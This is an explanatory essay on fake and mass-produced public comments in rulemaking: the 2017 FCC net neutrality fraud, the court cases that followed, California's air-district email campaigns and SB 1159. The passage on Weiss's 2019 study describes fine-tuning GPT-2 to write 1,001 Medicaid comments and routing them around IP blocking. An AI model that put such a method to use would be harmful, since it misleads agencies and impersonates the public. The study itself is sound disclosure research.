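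A trade association puts the cost at $60 million a year. It says companies would need engineers and lawyers on call around the clock, and it attaches staffing figures from eight members. Because the statute makes cost relevant and this estimate is twenty times the agency's $3 million, the agency has to respond, though it does not have to agree. It might show that large developers already keep security staff on call, or it might change the rule to accept a short notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later. If it does not respond, a court would probably find the rule arbitrary and capricious without deciding which figure is right. If the association had sent its estimate without supporting data, the agency could have dismissed it in a sentence. If the agency's own figure came from a study it never published, the association has a second argument, based on the airline-fee decision.

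The university group's data are the greatest threat to the rule because they undercut the reason for the threshold. Of the 400 incidents the group collected, 290 involved models below the threshold. The agency could lower the threshold, replace it with a rule covering any model with enough users, or keep it. If the group's data covered 1,900 models below the threshold and 100 above it, for example, the larger models would average 1.1 incidents each and the smaller ones about 0.15, so the threshold would still identify the models most likely to cause trouble.

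That is a good answer, but the agency has to give it in the preamble. If the agency ignores the data there and its lawyers first produce the calculation in court, the judge will disregard the calculation, just as the Supreme Court disregarded the late arguments against airbags. The rule would then very likely fail on the second *State Farm* ground. The Fifth Circuit would lean towards cancelling the rule. A court more willing to remand might leave it in force, since the agency seems able to repair it.

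The researchers wanted a broader rule, but the party that sues may well be a large developer that wants no rule. It can still use their data, much as the challengers in *Ohio* relied on an industry coalition's letter. It can also argue that "advanced" does not mean "trained with a lot of computing", and after *Loper Bright* the judge will decide that question without deferring to the agency. If that argument might succeed, and any commenter has hinted at it, the agency should also explain whether the 72-hour deadline could work without the computing threshold.

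## The 2017 net neutrality docket

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should treat all traffic alike, without blocking some of it, slowing it down or charging websites for priority. The FCC's power to enforce this principle depends on how it classifies broadband under the Communications Act. A "telecommunications service" carries information unchanged between points the user chooses. Its seller is a common carrier, which must charge reasonable rates and may not discriminate unreasonably. An "information service" offers the ability to acquire, store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications, and its seller has no common-carrier duties.

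Broadband has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service, and the FCC has moved it back and forth between the two categories. It classified broadband over telephone lines as a telecommunications service in 1998 and cable broadband as an information service in 2002. In 2015 a Democratic majority made all broadband a telecommunications service and banned blocking, throttling and paid priority. The industry sued and lost. In 2017 a Republican majority under Chairman Ajit Pai proposed reversing the 2015 decision, and it voted to do so that December. Between the proposal and the vote, the docket received more than 22 million comments, a record.

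In May 2021, the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments in the docket were fake. According to the Associated Press (Arbel 2021), a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal of net neutrality, and one student filed more than 7.7 million opposing it. Another 1.6 million opposing it came from a source the office could not identify, and many of those gave addresses outside the United States. More of the fake comments opposed the repeal than supported it.

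### Names from reward offers and a data breach

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and major industry trade associations, spent $4.2 million on the industry's comments, or about fifty cents each. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, which quotes the attorney general's report at length, says the group hoped the comments, along with press work and filings by sympathetic economists, would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported him.

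According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the campaign hired six lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. Nearly 80 per cent of the industry's comments came through "co-registration". People signing up for a reward, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a male enhancement product, would see an invitation beside the offer to join the campaign against net neutrality. If they accepted, the firm would record their consent and a comment would go to the FCC in their name. Online advertisements were supposed to bring in the rest. Had the firms actually done this, the result would have been a mass comment campaign with an unusual recruiting method but genuine names.

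The firms invented the consent instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* quotes the attorney general's finding that "in each case" the lead generators "simply resorted to fraud in order to meet their goals". In the best-documented example, the job passed from Broadband for America to a political consultancy, then to a second company, and finally to a small Californian advertising firm that BuzzFeed News identifies as LCX Digital. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign up, but nobody had. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that thieves had stolen and dumped online in 2016, and most of the others from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

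One comment against net neutrality carried the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Two senators, Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Pat Toomey, also found comments in their names expressing views they did not hold, and in 2018 they asked Pai to investigate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *N.Y. Attorney General*, 2021).

A 19-year-old college student in California wrote or obtained software that automatically filed 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under made-up names. This scheme was simpler than the industry's, though neither needed a language model. The industry's contractors attached real people's names and addresses to opinions those people had never expressed.

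### Who knew, and who paid

The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. It did find that the campaign's organisers ignored red flags and hid the industry's involvement. A long chain of contractors makes direct knowledge hard to prove, because each company sees only the list its own subcontractor delivers.

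In 2021 three lead generators agreed to pay penalties: Fluent $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000. Together they had supplied about 5.4 million comments, "all or nearly all" of them fraudulent. They also agreed to change how they run such campaigns.

A second round followed in May 2023, according to *3 companies to pay $615,000 in NY attorney general investigation* (2023), an Associated Press story reprinted by SHOOTonline. LCX and its principals agreed to pay $400,000 to New York and $100,000 to the San Diego District Attorney. Lead ID, which had separately fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, agreed to pay $30,000. Ifficient, which supplied more than 840,000 fake responses, agreed to pay $85,000, split between New York and Colorado. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023)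 explains that Ifficient knew two of its vendors had obtained names without consent but told its client that everyone had agreed.

Both rounds together total about $5 million, somewhat more than the whole campaign cost. The companies that funded the campaign paid none of it.

The three firms that settled in 2021 had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped generate over a million comments to the EPA, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the FCC. LCX had invented all or nearly all of its consent records in at least three more campaigns. Other federal dockets very likely still contain untraced false comments.

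### How the FCC treated the comments

Suspicions of fake comments were public well before the vote. In *NY AG Open Letter to the FCC*, New York Attorney General Schneiderman urged the agency to reconsider its refusal to help find out who had misused New Yorkers' identities. NextTV's *FCC Won't Turn Over Documents to N.Y. Attorney General* summarises the response from the FCC's general counsel, Tom Johnson, who wrote that the FCC considers the weight of comments, not their number, that the fakes had not affected its review, and that checking identities would take "massive resources". He doubted that a state could investigate a federal agency's rulemaking. He also thought that handing over server logs would put the comment system's security at risk, and that separating the legitimate addresses from the others might be impossible.

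Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner, replied that the FCC had evidence of fraud in its own files and was telling the victims it would not help. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2017) asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the misuse of identities in rulemaking generally. On the eve of the vote, a group of state attorneys general asked for a delay (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*), but the FCC voted on schedule. According to a dissenting statement published by the FCC, two million comments used stolen identities and half a million came from Russian addresses.

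The FCC's final order, *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018), addresses the matter in two paragraphs. The Commission wrote that it had focused on comments that bore on the legal and policy consequences of its decision, and had not relied on comments "devoid of substance" or on the "thousands" of near-identical ones that merely took a side. It said the APA did not require it to verify anyone's identity. It had also previously declined to apply its rules against false statements to rulemakings, out of concern that "collateral wrangling" over who was telling the truth would discourage people from taking part.

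The general counsel's argument about weight and number is sound as a statement of the law on significant comments, but it does not bear on the refusal to help New York, which is harder to defend. An agency can give fake comments no weight in its rule and still help the police find out who filed them.

### The consumer complaints

The FCC did use the number of comments when it wanted to keep other material out of the record. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, had filed a freedom of information request for consumers' informal complaints to the FCC under the 2015 rules. From June 2017 the FCC released nearly 70,000 pages of complaints, replies from internet companies and related correspondence. The Coalition asked the FCC to add these documents to the record and invite new comments on them.

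The FCC refused, saying that it had not verified the complaints, that most of them did not allege any breach of the net neutrality rules, and that the Coalition had had months to file whatever it thought relevant. It also argued that it had already received "over 22 million comments discussing consumers' view" of the 2015 order, so the complaints were unlikely to reveal a problem that everyone had missed. Two paragraphs later, the FCC disclaims reliance on non-substantive comments, some of them possibly filed under fake names. About four in five of the 22 million comments turned out to be fake, so the total was a poor reason to think that the FCC had already heard from consumers.

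Another doubtful reason the FCC gave was that it did not have to put the complaints in the record because it was not relying on them. The ACUS definition depends on whether the agency considered the documents, and the FCC said in the same paragraph that it had routinely reviewed the complaints for two years.

The practical loss was smaller than critics suggested. By the FCC's account, on 1 December, two weeks before the vote, the Coalition itself filed everything it had received, together with an expert analysis. The dissent still objected that 50,000 complaints were "inexplicably missing from the record", and the Coalition did not get a formal chance for others to comment on the documents.

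In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit rejected the Coalition's objection in one paragraph, reasoning that the FCC has broad discretion over its own procedure. The court likewise upheld the FCC's denial of a motion by INCOMPAS, a trade association, to bring in confidential documents that internet companies had supplied in four earlier merger reviews. The FCC had promised those companies that nobody would use the documents in later proceedings, and the court accepted that as one reason for leaving them out. Someone hoping to use an AI developer's confidential filings with one agency to support a different rule would face the same obstacle.

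### Why most of the repeal survived

The main question in *Mozilla* was whether the FCC could lawfully classify broadband as an information service. The Supreme Court had largely answered it in *Brand X* (2005), which upheld the FCC's 2002 decision to classify cable broadband that way. The Communications Act defines both information and telecommunications services by what a company "offers", and the Court found that word ambiguous because it could refer to the finished product or to each of its components.

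Internet access comes with features that process information. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a web address into the numerical address of the right computer, and caching keeps copies of popular material close to the user so that it loads faster. The FCC argued again in 2018 that these features are inseparable from the transmission, so the customer is buying a single information service. *Chevron* was still good law, so the court only had to find the FCC's reading reasonable. It had upheld the opposite classification in 2016 for the same reason.

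Judge Millett joined the decision but thought the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service". She pointed out that more than twenty other companies now offered DNS for free, and that caching does not work on encrypted traffic, which had grown from 2 per cent of the total in 2010 to more than half in 2017. But she felt bound by *Brand X* and invited the Supreme Court or Congress to step in.

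The challengers also argued that the FCC's reasoning was arbitrary, and mostly failed. The FCC had argued that antitrust and consumer protection law would deal with internet companies that blocked or slowed traffic. The judges called its analysis of those laws "anemic" and said that it "barely survives arbitrary and capricious review". It survived because the FCC had at least considered the question and was also relying on market competition and disclosure rules. The court also accepted a cost-benefit analysis with few numbers, since the record held little data and the challengers had not shown that better figures were available. *Prometheus*, two years later, also upheld an FCC decision based on thin evidence.

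The court did strike down one part of the order, which would have barred states from adopting stricter rules. Once the FCC had decided that its common-carrier powers did not cover broadband, it had no authority left to override the states.

### Three gaps that commenters had pointed out

The court sent three questions back to the FCC. State and local governments had raised all three in court, and on each one the judges found that the FCC had failed to address a specific point in the comments.

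The most serious was public safety. Congress created the FCC partly to promote "safety of life and property", so the agency had to consider the subject. The comments that the court relied on came mainly from three sources:

- Santa Clara County, California, explained that it and its fire department coordinate their response to emergencies through a web-based operations centre, which works only if people can reach it on equal terms. Its system for sending evacuation orders and fire warnings also runs over the internet.
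- The California Public Utilities Commission warned that the repeal could impair governments' ability to inform the public in a crisis.
- Catherine Sandoval, a former member of that commission, described programmes that ask households and connected devices to save power during fires, and a tablet-based tool that a utility developed after an earthquake to find gas leaks.

The county raised the most damaging objection. The FCC's central argument for the repeal relied on enforcement after the fact, and the county replied that nobody can undo the harm when an evacuation warning arrives too late. The FCC did not answer this objection in its order. Most of the county's comments seem to have arrived outside the comment period, but the court considered them because the FCC never objected to the timing.

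Both sides then tried to bring in later events. In June 2018, six months after the repeal order, Verizon slowed the connection of Santa Clara firefighters while they were battling a wildfire. The county had feared exactly this, but the judges refused to consider it because the FCC did not have this evidence when it decided. The FCC's lawyers argued that Verizon had responded to the outcry with a better plan for emergency services, which showed that light regulation worked. The court applied the same rule and refused to consider that too. Industry lawyers then cited four passages of the order that they said dealt with public safety, but the judges found that none did.

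The second gap concerned pole attachments, the cables that companies string along utility poles. Section 224 of the Communications Act entitles cable television systems and telecommunications carriers to attach their lines on fair terms. Once broadband becomes an information service, a company that sells only broadband is neither. The FCC had asked about this problem in its proposal. The governments answered that some broadband companies might use the change to evade state safety rules for poles, and that new competitors would lose their right of access to the poles. The passages the court cites take up seven pages of the papers before it.

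The FCC accepted in one part of the order that section 224 would no longer apply to broadband, but in another part it reminded pole owners of their duties under section 224. The court wrote, "Both cannot be true." The FCC had a sensible explanation for companies that send telephone calls and broadband down the same line, but not for companies that sell broadband alone.

The last gap concerned Lifeline, which gives people on low incomes $9.25 a month towards phone or internet service. The statute pays the subsidy only to common carriers, and after the repeal broadband companies no longer counted as common carriers for their broadband service. Several commenters pointed this out. The FCC wrote that it "need not address" the concern, and later told the court that it could address it in future proceedings. The judges replied that a future proceeding cannot restore the subsidy if the statute rules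 it out.

An unanswered comment did not always lead to a remand. NTCH, another challenger, complained that the FCC had ignored its comments on what companies charge for mobile data roaming. The court held that the FCC did not have to respond, because NTCH had not shown why roaming charges would be important enough to change the classification.

The judges left the repeal in force while the FCC worked on the three questions. They thought the agency might well be able to answer them, and after years of reversals they declined to "yet again flick the on-off switch" of common-carrier regulation. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, complained that the FCC then put all three questions into one four-page notice and allowed 40 days for comment. The comments from Santa Clara and the others had led the FCC to reconsider three issues, but the agency kept the repeal (FCC, 2021).

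### Whether the fraud did any legal harm

The fake comments probably did not affect the legal validity of the repeal. They contained no fact or argument that the FCC had to answer. The comments that caused trouble in court had identifiable authors and described particular systems, poles and subsidies. Courts also do not set aside a rule for a procedural mistake that harmed nobody, and a challenger would have struggled to show that the fakes changed the vote, especially since more of them opposed the repeal than supported it.

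But *Mozilla* supports this view less strongly than it appears to. The procedural part of the opinion covers only the complaints and the merger documents, so the judges did not decide what should happen when a challenge is based on fraud of this scale. The FCC also relied on the total of 22 million comments when it refused to add the complaints, and the fraud would have undermined that refusal if the total had been its only reason.

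A flood of comments could also do legal harm by causing an agency to overlook a good one, but there is little sign that this happened here. The FCC knew about the pole-attachment and Lifeline problems and answered them badly. Public safety is the only one of the three issues that it might conceivably have overlooked because of the volume, and it never told the court that it had.

The FCC's critics respond mostly with arguments about trust. The impersonation hurt people. One told the attorney general's office that it was "extremely sick and disrespectful" to use a dead father's name in this way. The industry commissioned these comments so that Pai could claim public support, not to win a lawsuit, and a false claim of support can influence people before any judge sees the rule. The several million people who probably did submit comments themselves were also harmed, because nobody could easily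 tell their comments from the rest.

The argument about wasted staff time is weaker. Johnson's letter referred to the "massive resources" needed to check identities, which the FCC chose not to do. The FCC's order also states that the comments "in no way impeded" its work. The clearest burden was on state investigators, who were still settling cases in 2023.

### The Sixth Circuit settles the classification

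In April 2024 the FCC, with a Democratic majority again, voted three to two to restore the 2015 classification and the bans on blocking, throttling and paid priority. Industry groups sued, and the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, suspended the new rules that August and set them aside on 2 January 2025 in *In re MCP No. 185*.

The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* between the FCC's vote and the ruling. The Sixth Circuit therefore decided for itself what the statute means, rather than asking whether the FCC's reading was reasonable, as the D.C. Circuit had in 2016 and 2019. It held that broadband companies offer an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve information, even when someone else has produced and stored it. The FCC had put the same argument first in its 2018 order, ahead of the one about DNS and caching.

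On that reading, a better record would not have saved the 2024 rules. Even if the FCC had collected many more accurate accounts like Santa Clara's and answered them all in the preamble, broadband would still have been an information service. Unless another court disagrees, restoring the federal rules now requires an act of Congress. States have more freedom to regulate because *Mozilla* struck down the FCC's ban on stricter state rules, and California has its own net neutrality law.

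## The disputed emails on Southern California's air rules

The contractors who faked comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket needed only templates and other people's names. In October 2019 the researcher Max Weiss tested whether a language model could write comments that did not look copied, as he describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*.

Weiss chose a Medicaid.gov comment page on Idaho's request for a federal waiver. The waiver would let the state impose work requirements on some people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal officials have to take comments on waiver requests, as they do on proposed rules. Courts had already blocked similar waivers in three states where officials had not dealt properly with comments about whether the change served Medicaid's purpose.

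Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released that year, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals from 17 other states, after replacing their place names with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 new comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A short program then posted them from an ordinary laptop over four days, pausing at irregular intervals so that the submissions would look human. The website began blocking the laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. The 1,001 generated comments made up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 that the site received. Weiss estimated that such an operation would cost under $100.

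He then asked 108 online workers, who had passed a screening test on more obvious examples, to tell the generated comments from the others. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. They mostly guessed "human", so they caught only 31 per cent of the generated comments. They also mistook some real comments for generated ones, including a few whose senders had left in the words "Insert Comment Here" from a form letter.

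The test made the model look a little better than it was, because Weiss had thrown out the bad half of the comments he read and the workers spent about 13 seconds on each one. Agency staff who know the subject might have done better. But many of the comments made legally relevant arguments, for instance that people would lose coverage and few would find work. These arguments had helped defeat the earlier waivers, and an official would have had to address them whoever the author was. Others contained invented testimony. One claimed to come from a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho, and no reader could have checked that from the text. On the first working day after the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew all 1,001 comments.

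Nobody now needs to train a model on old comments or weed out nonsense by hand, because a current model will write a thousand different letters on request, in the voice of a landlord or a retired nurse. Detection has improved much less. Detection software uses word patterns to estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a passage, and a short letter contains little text to analyze. Even a correct result may not help much, because many honest people now draft their letters with a chatbot. A 2025 case showed how hard these questions are to settle.

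### A seven to five vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Its staff write the rules, and a board of 13 members votes on them. Many members also hold local elected office, such as county supervisor or city councillor.

After nearly two years' work, the district's staff proposed two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have required manufacturers to make electric heat pumps 30 per cent of their sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036, and to pay fees of $50 to $500 on gas appliances. People could still have bought them. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs.

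The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items before it attract fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 it rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee, with no timetable for their return.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that has advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that broke the story in February 2026, reports that Klink did not answer questions about who paid or how much. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but this doesn't establish that Sempra paid for the emails.

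### How a contact list becomes 20,000 letters

Advocacy platforms existed long before language models. The client or the platform supplies a list of names and addresses, and software matches each address to the officials who represent it. The platform then contacts the people on the list by email, text message or advertisement, with a link to a page with a draft letter. Anyone who agrees presses a button, and the platform sends the letter to the right official in that person's name.

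The older platforms sent identical letters, so staff could easily count the copies and put them aside. To vary the wording, a campaign can write several versions of each phrase and let the software choose among them. Weiss gives an example from the net neutrality docket in which a sentence has eight parts with three options for each, enough for 6,561 versions. A campaign can also give a language model its arguments and a few facts about each sender, such as their town, and ask for a new letter each time. According to Futurism, CiviClick advertises an AI message generator, "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines and message bodies.

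None of this is dishonest if the person named has read the letter and agreed to it. But the software can produce and send the letter even if that person never saw it, and the official who receives it cannot tell whether they did.

Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said they needed "real emails from real voters". Clevinger said the company approached more than half a million people from its "database of advocates" and "drove personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters. That is about one message for every 25 people approached. The campaign had two rounds because the staff amended the rules halfway through and pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink said the second round brought in three times as many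 emails as the first, and credited CiviClick with "the ultimate difference".

Klink misdescribed parts of the proposal, saying that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that new buildings would have had to be all-electric. If the emails contained the same errors, many genuine senders may have been objecting to something the board was not considering.

He also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. The guarantee is not evidence of fraud, but it gives a supplier a reason not to check carefully where the last few thousand names come from. The firms that fabricated consent in 2017 were under similar pressure to meet targets.

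Clevinger has since told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, while confirming that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly sceptical. Nobody has published proof either way.

### Five replies

The staff grew suspicious because of the volume of emails and the oddities in them. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address proves little, since a platform that sends letters for its users may well send them from its own account. The misdirected thanks could be a software error or a person's mistake.

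The district's cybersecurity team then wrote to some of the people named to ask whether they had sent the messages or authorised anyone else to. Takemura gives the number as 172, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* as roughly 175. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

If those three people are right, somebody used their names without permission, and that alone is a good reason to investigate. They could be mistaken, though, because someone who tapped a button in a text message may not later remember it as writing to an air district.

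Five replies are too few to show how many of the other 20,000 emails used false names. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of false names would run from about 15 to 95 per cent, or from 3,000 emails to 19,000. They probably were not a random sample. The staff had already reviewed the emails for suspicious language and metadata, and if staff wrote first to the most doubtful senders, the check would overstate the problem. The missing replies could bias the result in either direction. People who found that their names had been misused might be keener to reply than people who had sent a letter, or they might delete an unexpected message from an agency they had never contacted. If all 167 people who did not answer had sent their emails, the share of false names among those contacted would be under 2 per cent. If none of them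 had, it would be 99 per cent.

The district also concluded that the replies were too few to judge the whole batch. A useful estimate, accurate to within about five percentage points, would take some 400 replies from senders picked at random. At the rate people answered the first time, the staff would have to write to nearly 14,000 people to get that many, so telephoning would make more sense.

Others have gone beyond the evidence, which supports only three denials by supposed senders and leaves open whether AI was used. A group of local government associations told the state legislature that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" of the supposed senders had denied knowledge of them. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a reprinted Sierra Club press release, refers to more than 20,000 "AI-generated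 comments". (An astroturf campaign passes off paid-for opinion as a grassroots movement.)

The Sierra Club and its allies have put the names into a public search tool so that people can check whether someone filed a comment in their name (Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney*). The tool could turn up many more cases, which would matter to a prosecutor. It won't show what share of the comments were filed without permission, because people who did send their letters have no reason to report it.

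The district is considering a secure portal and human verification. Weiss suggested a similar check, in which the website sends a code to the commenter's email address or phone and counts the comment only once the person enters it. This kind of check deals with false names whether a person or a model wrote the text. But people could no longer comment anonymously, and an organisation with enough money could still set up thousands of addresses, though doing so would leave evidence. Plummer, who wants the emails investigated, told Planning Magazine that extra safeguards would also discourage real people from taking part.

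### The Bay Area emails

The evidence of false names is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the campaign seems to have been much smaller. Board members of the Bay Area Air District, which covers nine counties, received emails through a different platform, Speak4, which also advertises AI features. The emails came from the Common Sense Coalition, which is backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and the Western States Petroleum Association.

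A watchdog group, the Energy and Policy Institute, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. Journalists contacted people named in them, and at least ten said they had not sent one, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’*. That is at least 12 per cent of the emails obtained, and the share could be higher because nobody has shown that the other 75 are genuine.

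The emails asked for studies of the rules' social and economic effects. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) objects that the district already has to carry out such studies and that the emails went privately to board members. An email sent to a board member but not filed in a public docket may influence a vote without opponents or a judge knowing it exists. In this case, it took a records request to make the emails public.

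CiviClick has faced similar complaints in North Carolina. Two county commissioners there replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the people named as senders told them they had not sent the emails.

Supporters of clean-air rules also run email campaigns. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has invited people to write to the Bay Area district through its website (*Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*). Organising people to send prepared letters is ordinary politics. The complaint against the two industry campaigns is that some of the people named as senders never agreed to take part.

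### Criminal investigations and a new law

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. In March, Bay Area groups asked Bonta and three more district attorneys to look into Speak4. Twenty-two state and local elected officials then wrote to all five prosecutors about both campaigns. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in the spring.

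Prosecutors could look to laws on identity fraud and consumer protection, and the New York settlements over the net neutrality comments show that consumer protection law can reach this kind of conduct. California's 2019 law on bots is less useful because it covers bots that mislead people to sell something or to influence a vote in an election, and an air board's vote is not an election.

Christopher Cabaldon, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. At a hearing he asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting (CalMatters). The final votes were 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 30 September.

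The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) provides that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots are not a "person", "interested person" or "member of the public" under the state's administrative procedure, open-meeting, public-records and environmental review laws. It also adds a section that forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not file many more than an ordinary person would.

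The first part may change little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for legislators, notes that no agency was treating AI as a person, so the effect was "not entirely clear". The first part could matter most to state agencies, which must respond to every objection to a proposed regulation. If an autonomous program files 5,000 objections on its own behalf, an agency can now argue that no "interested person" made them, but it first has to establish that no human was behind them. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI companies must provide under another California statute, but those tools check images, audio and video, while comments are mostly text.

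Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may speak at local meetings under an alias, and that officials could not reliably separate humans from machines without prying into commenters' identities. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency might declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and ignore their records request or comment. The committee's amendments protecting people who use AI for their own comments address some of these concerns, but they leave officials to decide how many comments are too many.

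The ban on false representation is the more useful part, and it covers local bodies such as air districts. Its main weakness is that it applies only where someone used AI, which the 2017 contractors did not need. If CiviClick's denial is true, the new section would not have covered the South Coast emails either, however many of the names were false. The law also came too late for those emails. A simpler ban on knowingly filing a comment under someone else's name without permission, with or without AI, would have covered both cases.

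### What the rules' supporters could do

The FCC could say in 2017 that the number of comments did not matter. A board of local politicians is in a different position because voters generally expect a county supervisor to vote against a rule that constituents dislike, and counting comments is the obvious way to measure that dislike.

There is some evidence that the emails influenced the vote. Evan George, who works at a UCLA environmental law centre, watched the meeting and recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One, Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the outcome, and Klink agrees. The insiders and Klink both have a reason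 to exaggerate, since the staff had lost a proposal they had worked on for two years and Klink was advertising a success.

The board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed to the rules. The local US attorney had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many objected to the cost. The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had changed sides, but nobody can say whether the emails account for two votes.

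That would make a lawsuit difficult, and the board's decision to reject the rules makes it harder. If the board had adopted them, the gas company could have sued and attacked the staff report, the cost estimate and the formal findings. California law requires an air district to make findings before it adopts a rule, for instance that the rule is necessary and within the district's powers, but not when it votes a rule down. Seven members voted against the rules, possibly for seven different reasons, so a judge would have no single explanation to test the way the Supreme Court tested the one for repealing the airbag requirement.

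Federal law has a similar gap. Courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, but only with great deference. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the best-known exception, the Supreme Court overturned the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The challengers had filed a formal petition, and the EPA had denied it in writing for reasons the Court found had little to do with the statute.

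In California the rules' supporters would ask a court for a writ of mandate, which orders officials to do their legal duty. A judge can order a board to follow the required procedure but will not normally tell it how to vote. The supporters could argue that forged emails made the hearing unfair. But their evidence became public eight months after the vote, and California courts also largely confine themselves to the record in cases like this. In *Western States Petroleum Association v. Superior Court* (1995), the state's Supreme Court left a narrow exception for evidence that existed before the decision and that nobody could have produced in time with reasonable diligence. Forged emails might fit, since the forgery would have happened before the vote and only the senders could have known of it. The supporters would still need far more evidence than three denials, and if they won, the likely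 result would be a new vote.

A claim under the federal Clean Air Act might be more promising, because it need not involve the emails. States and their air districts have to submit plans for meeting federal standards, and once the EPA approves a plan, residents can sue to enforce the commitments in it. The Coalition for Clean Air, a campaign group, points out that the region has missed federal and state standards for more than three decades. If the district committed in an approved plan to the cuts these rules were meant to deliver, a court could require it to make them, but would probably let the district choose how.

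People may have claims against whoever misused their names. As with the net neutrality comments, penalties would fall on the contractors and would not change the decision. The supporters' quickest remedy is therefore political. The proposals are still with the committee, and the board can bring them back and vote again without waiting for a court or a prosecutor.

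## Comment counts on Regulations.gov and what numbers are worth

Regulations.gov shows the total number of comments on each docket, and reporters and campaigners often quote it. Until September 2026, anyone could add as many as 999,999 to that total by filing a single comment.

### A million comments overnight

The comment form asked anyone who uploaded a file whether it held the views of several people or organisations. Those who answered yes then typed in how many, and the site added that number to the docket's total without anyone checking it. This let a campaign group legitimately put 20,000 members' letters in one file and have them all counted, which saved the agency from handling 20,000 submissions.

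In July 2026, Christopher Marcum, a former federal official, and Abigail Haddad, who builds tools for analysing dockets, tested whether a single filing could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov. They chose a Bureau of Land Management docket on how to treat wilderness in its land-use plans, which showed 310 comments on the morning of 16 July. They filed one comment with an attachment and declared that it represented 999,999 people or organisations. By the next day the total had passed one million, although the Bureau had posted only 301 comments. They published the result as *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026).

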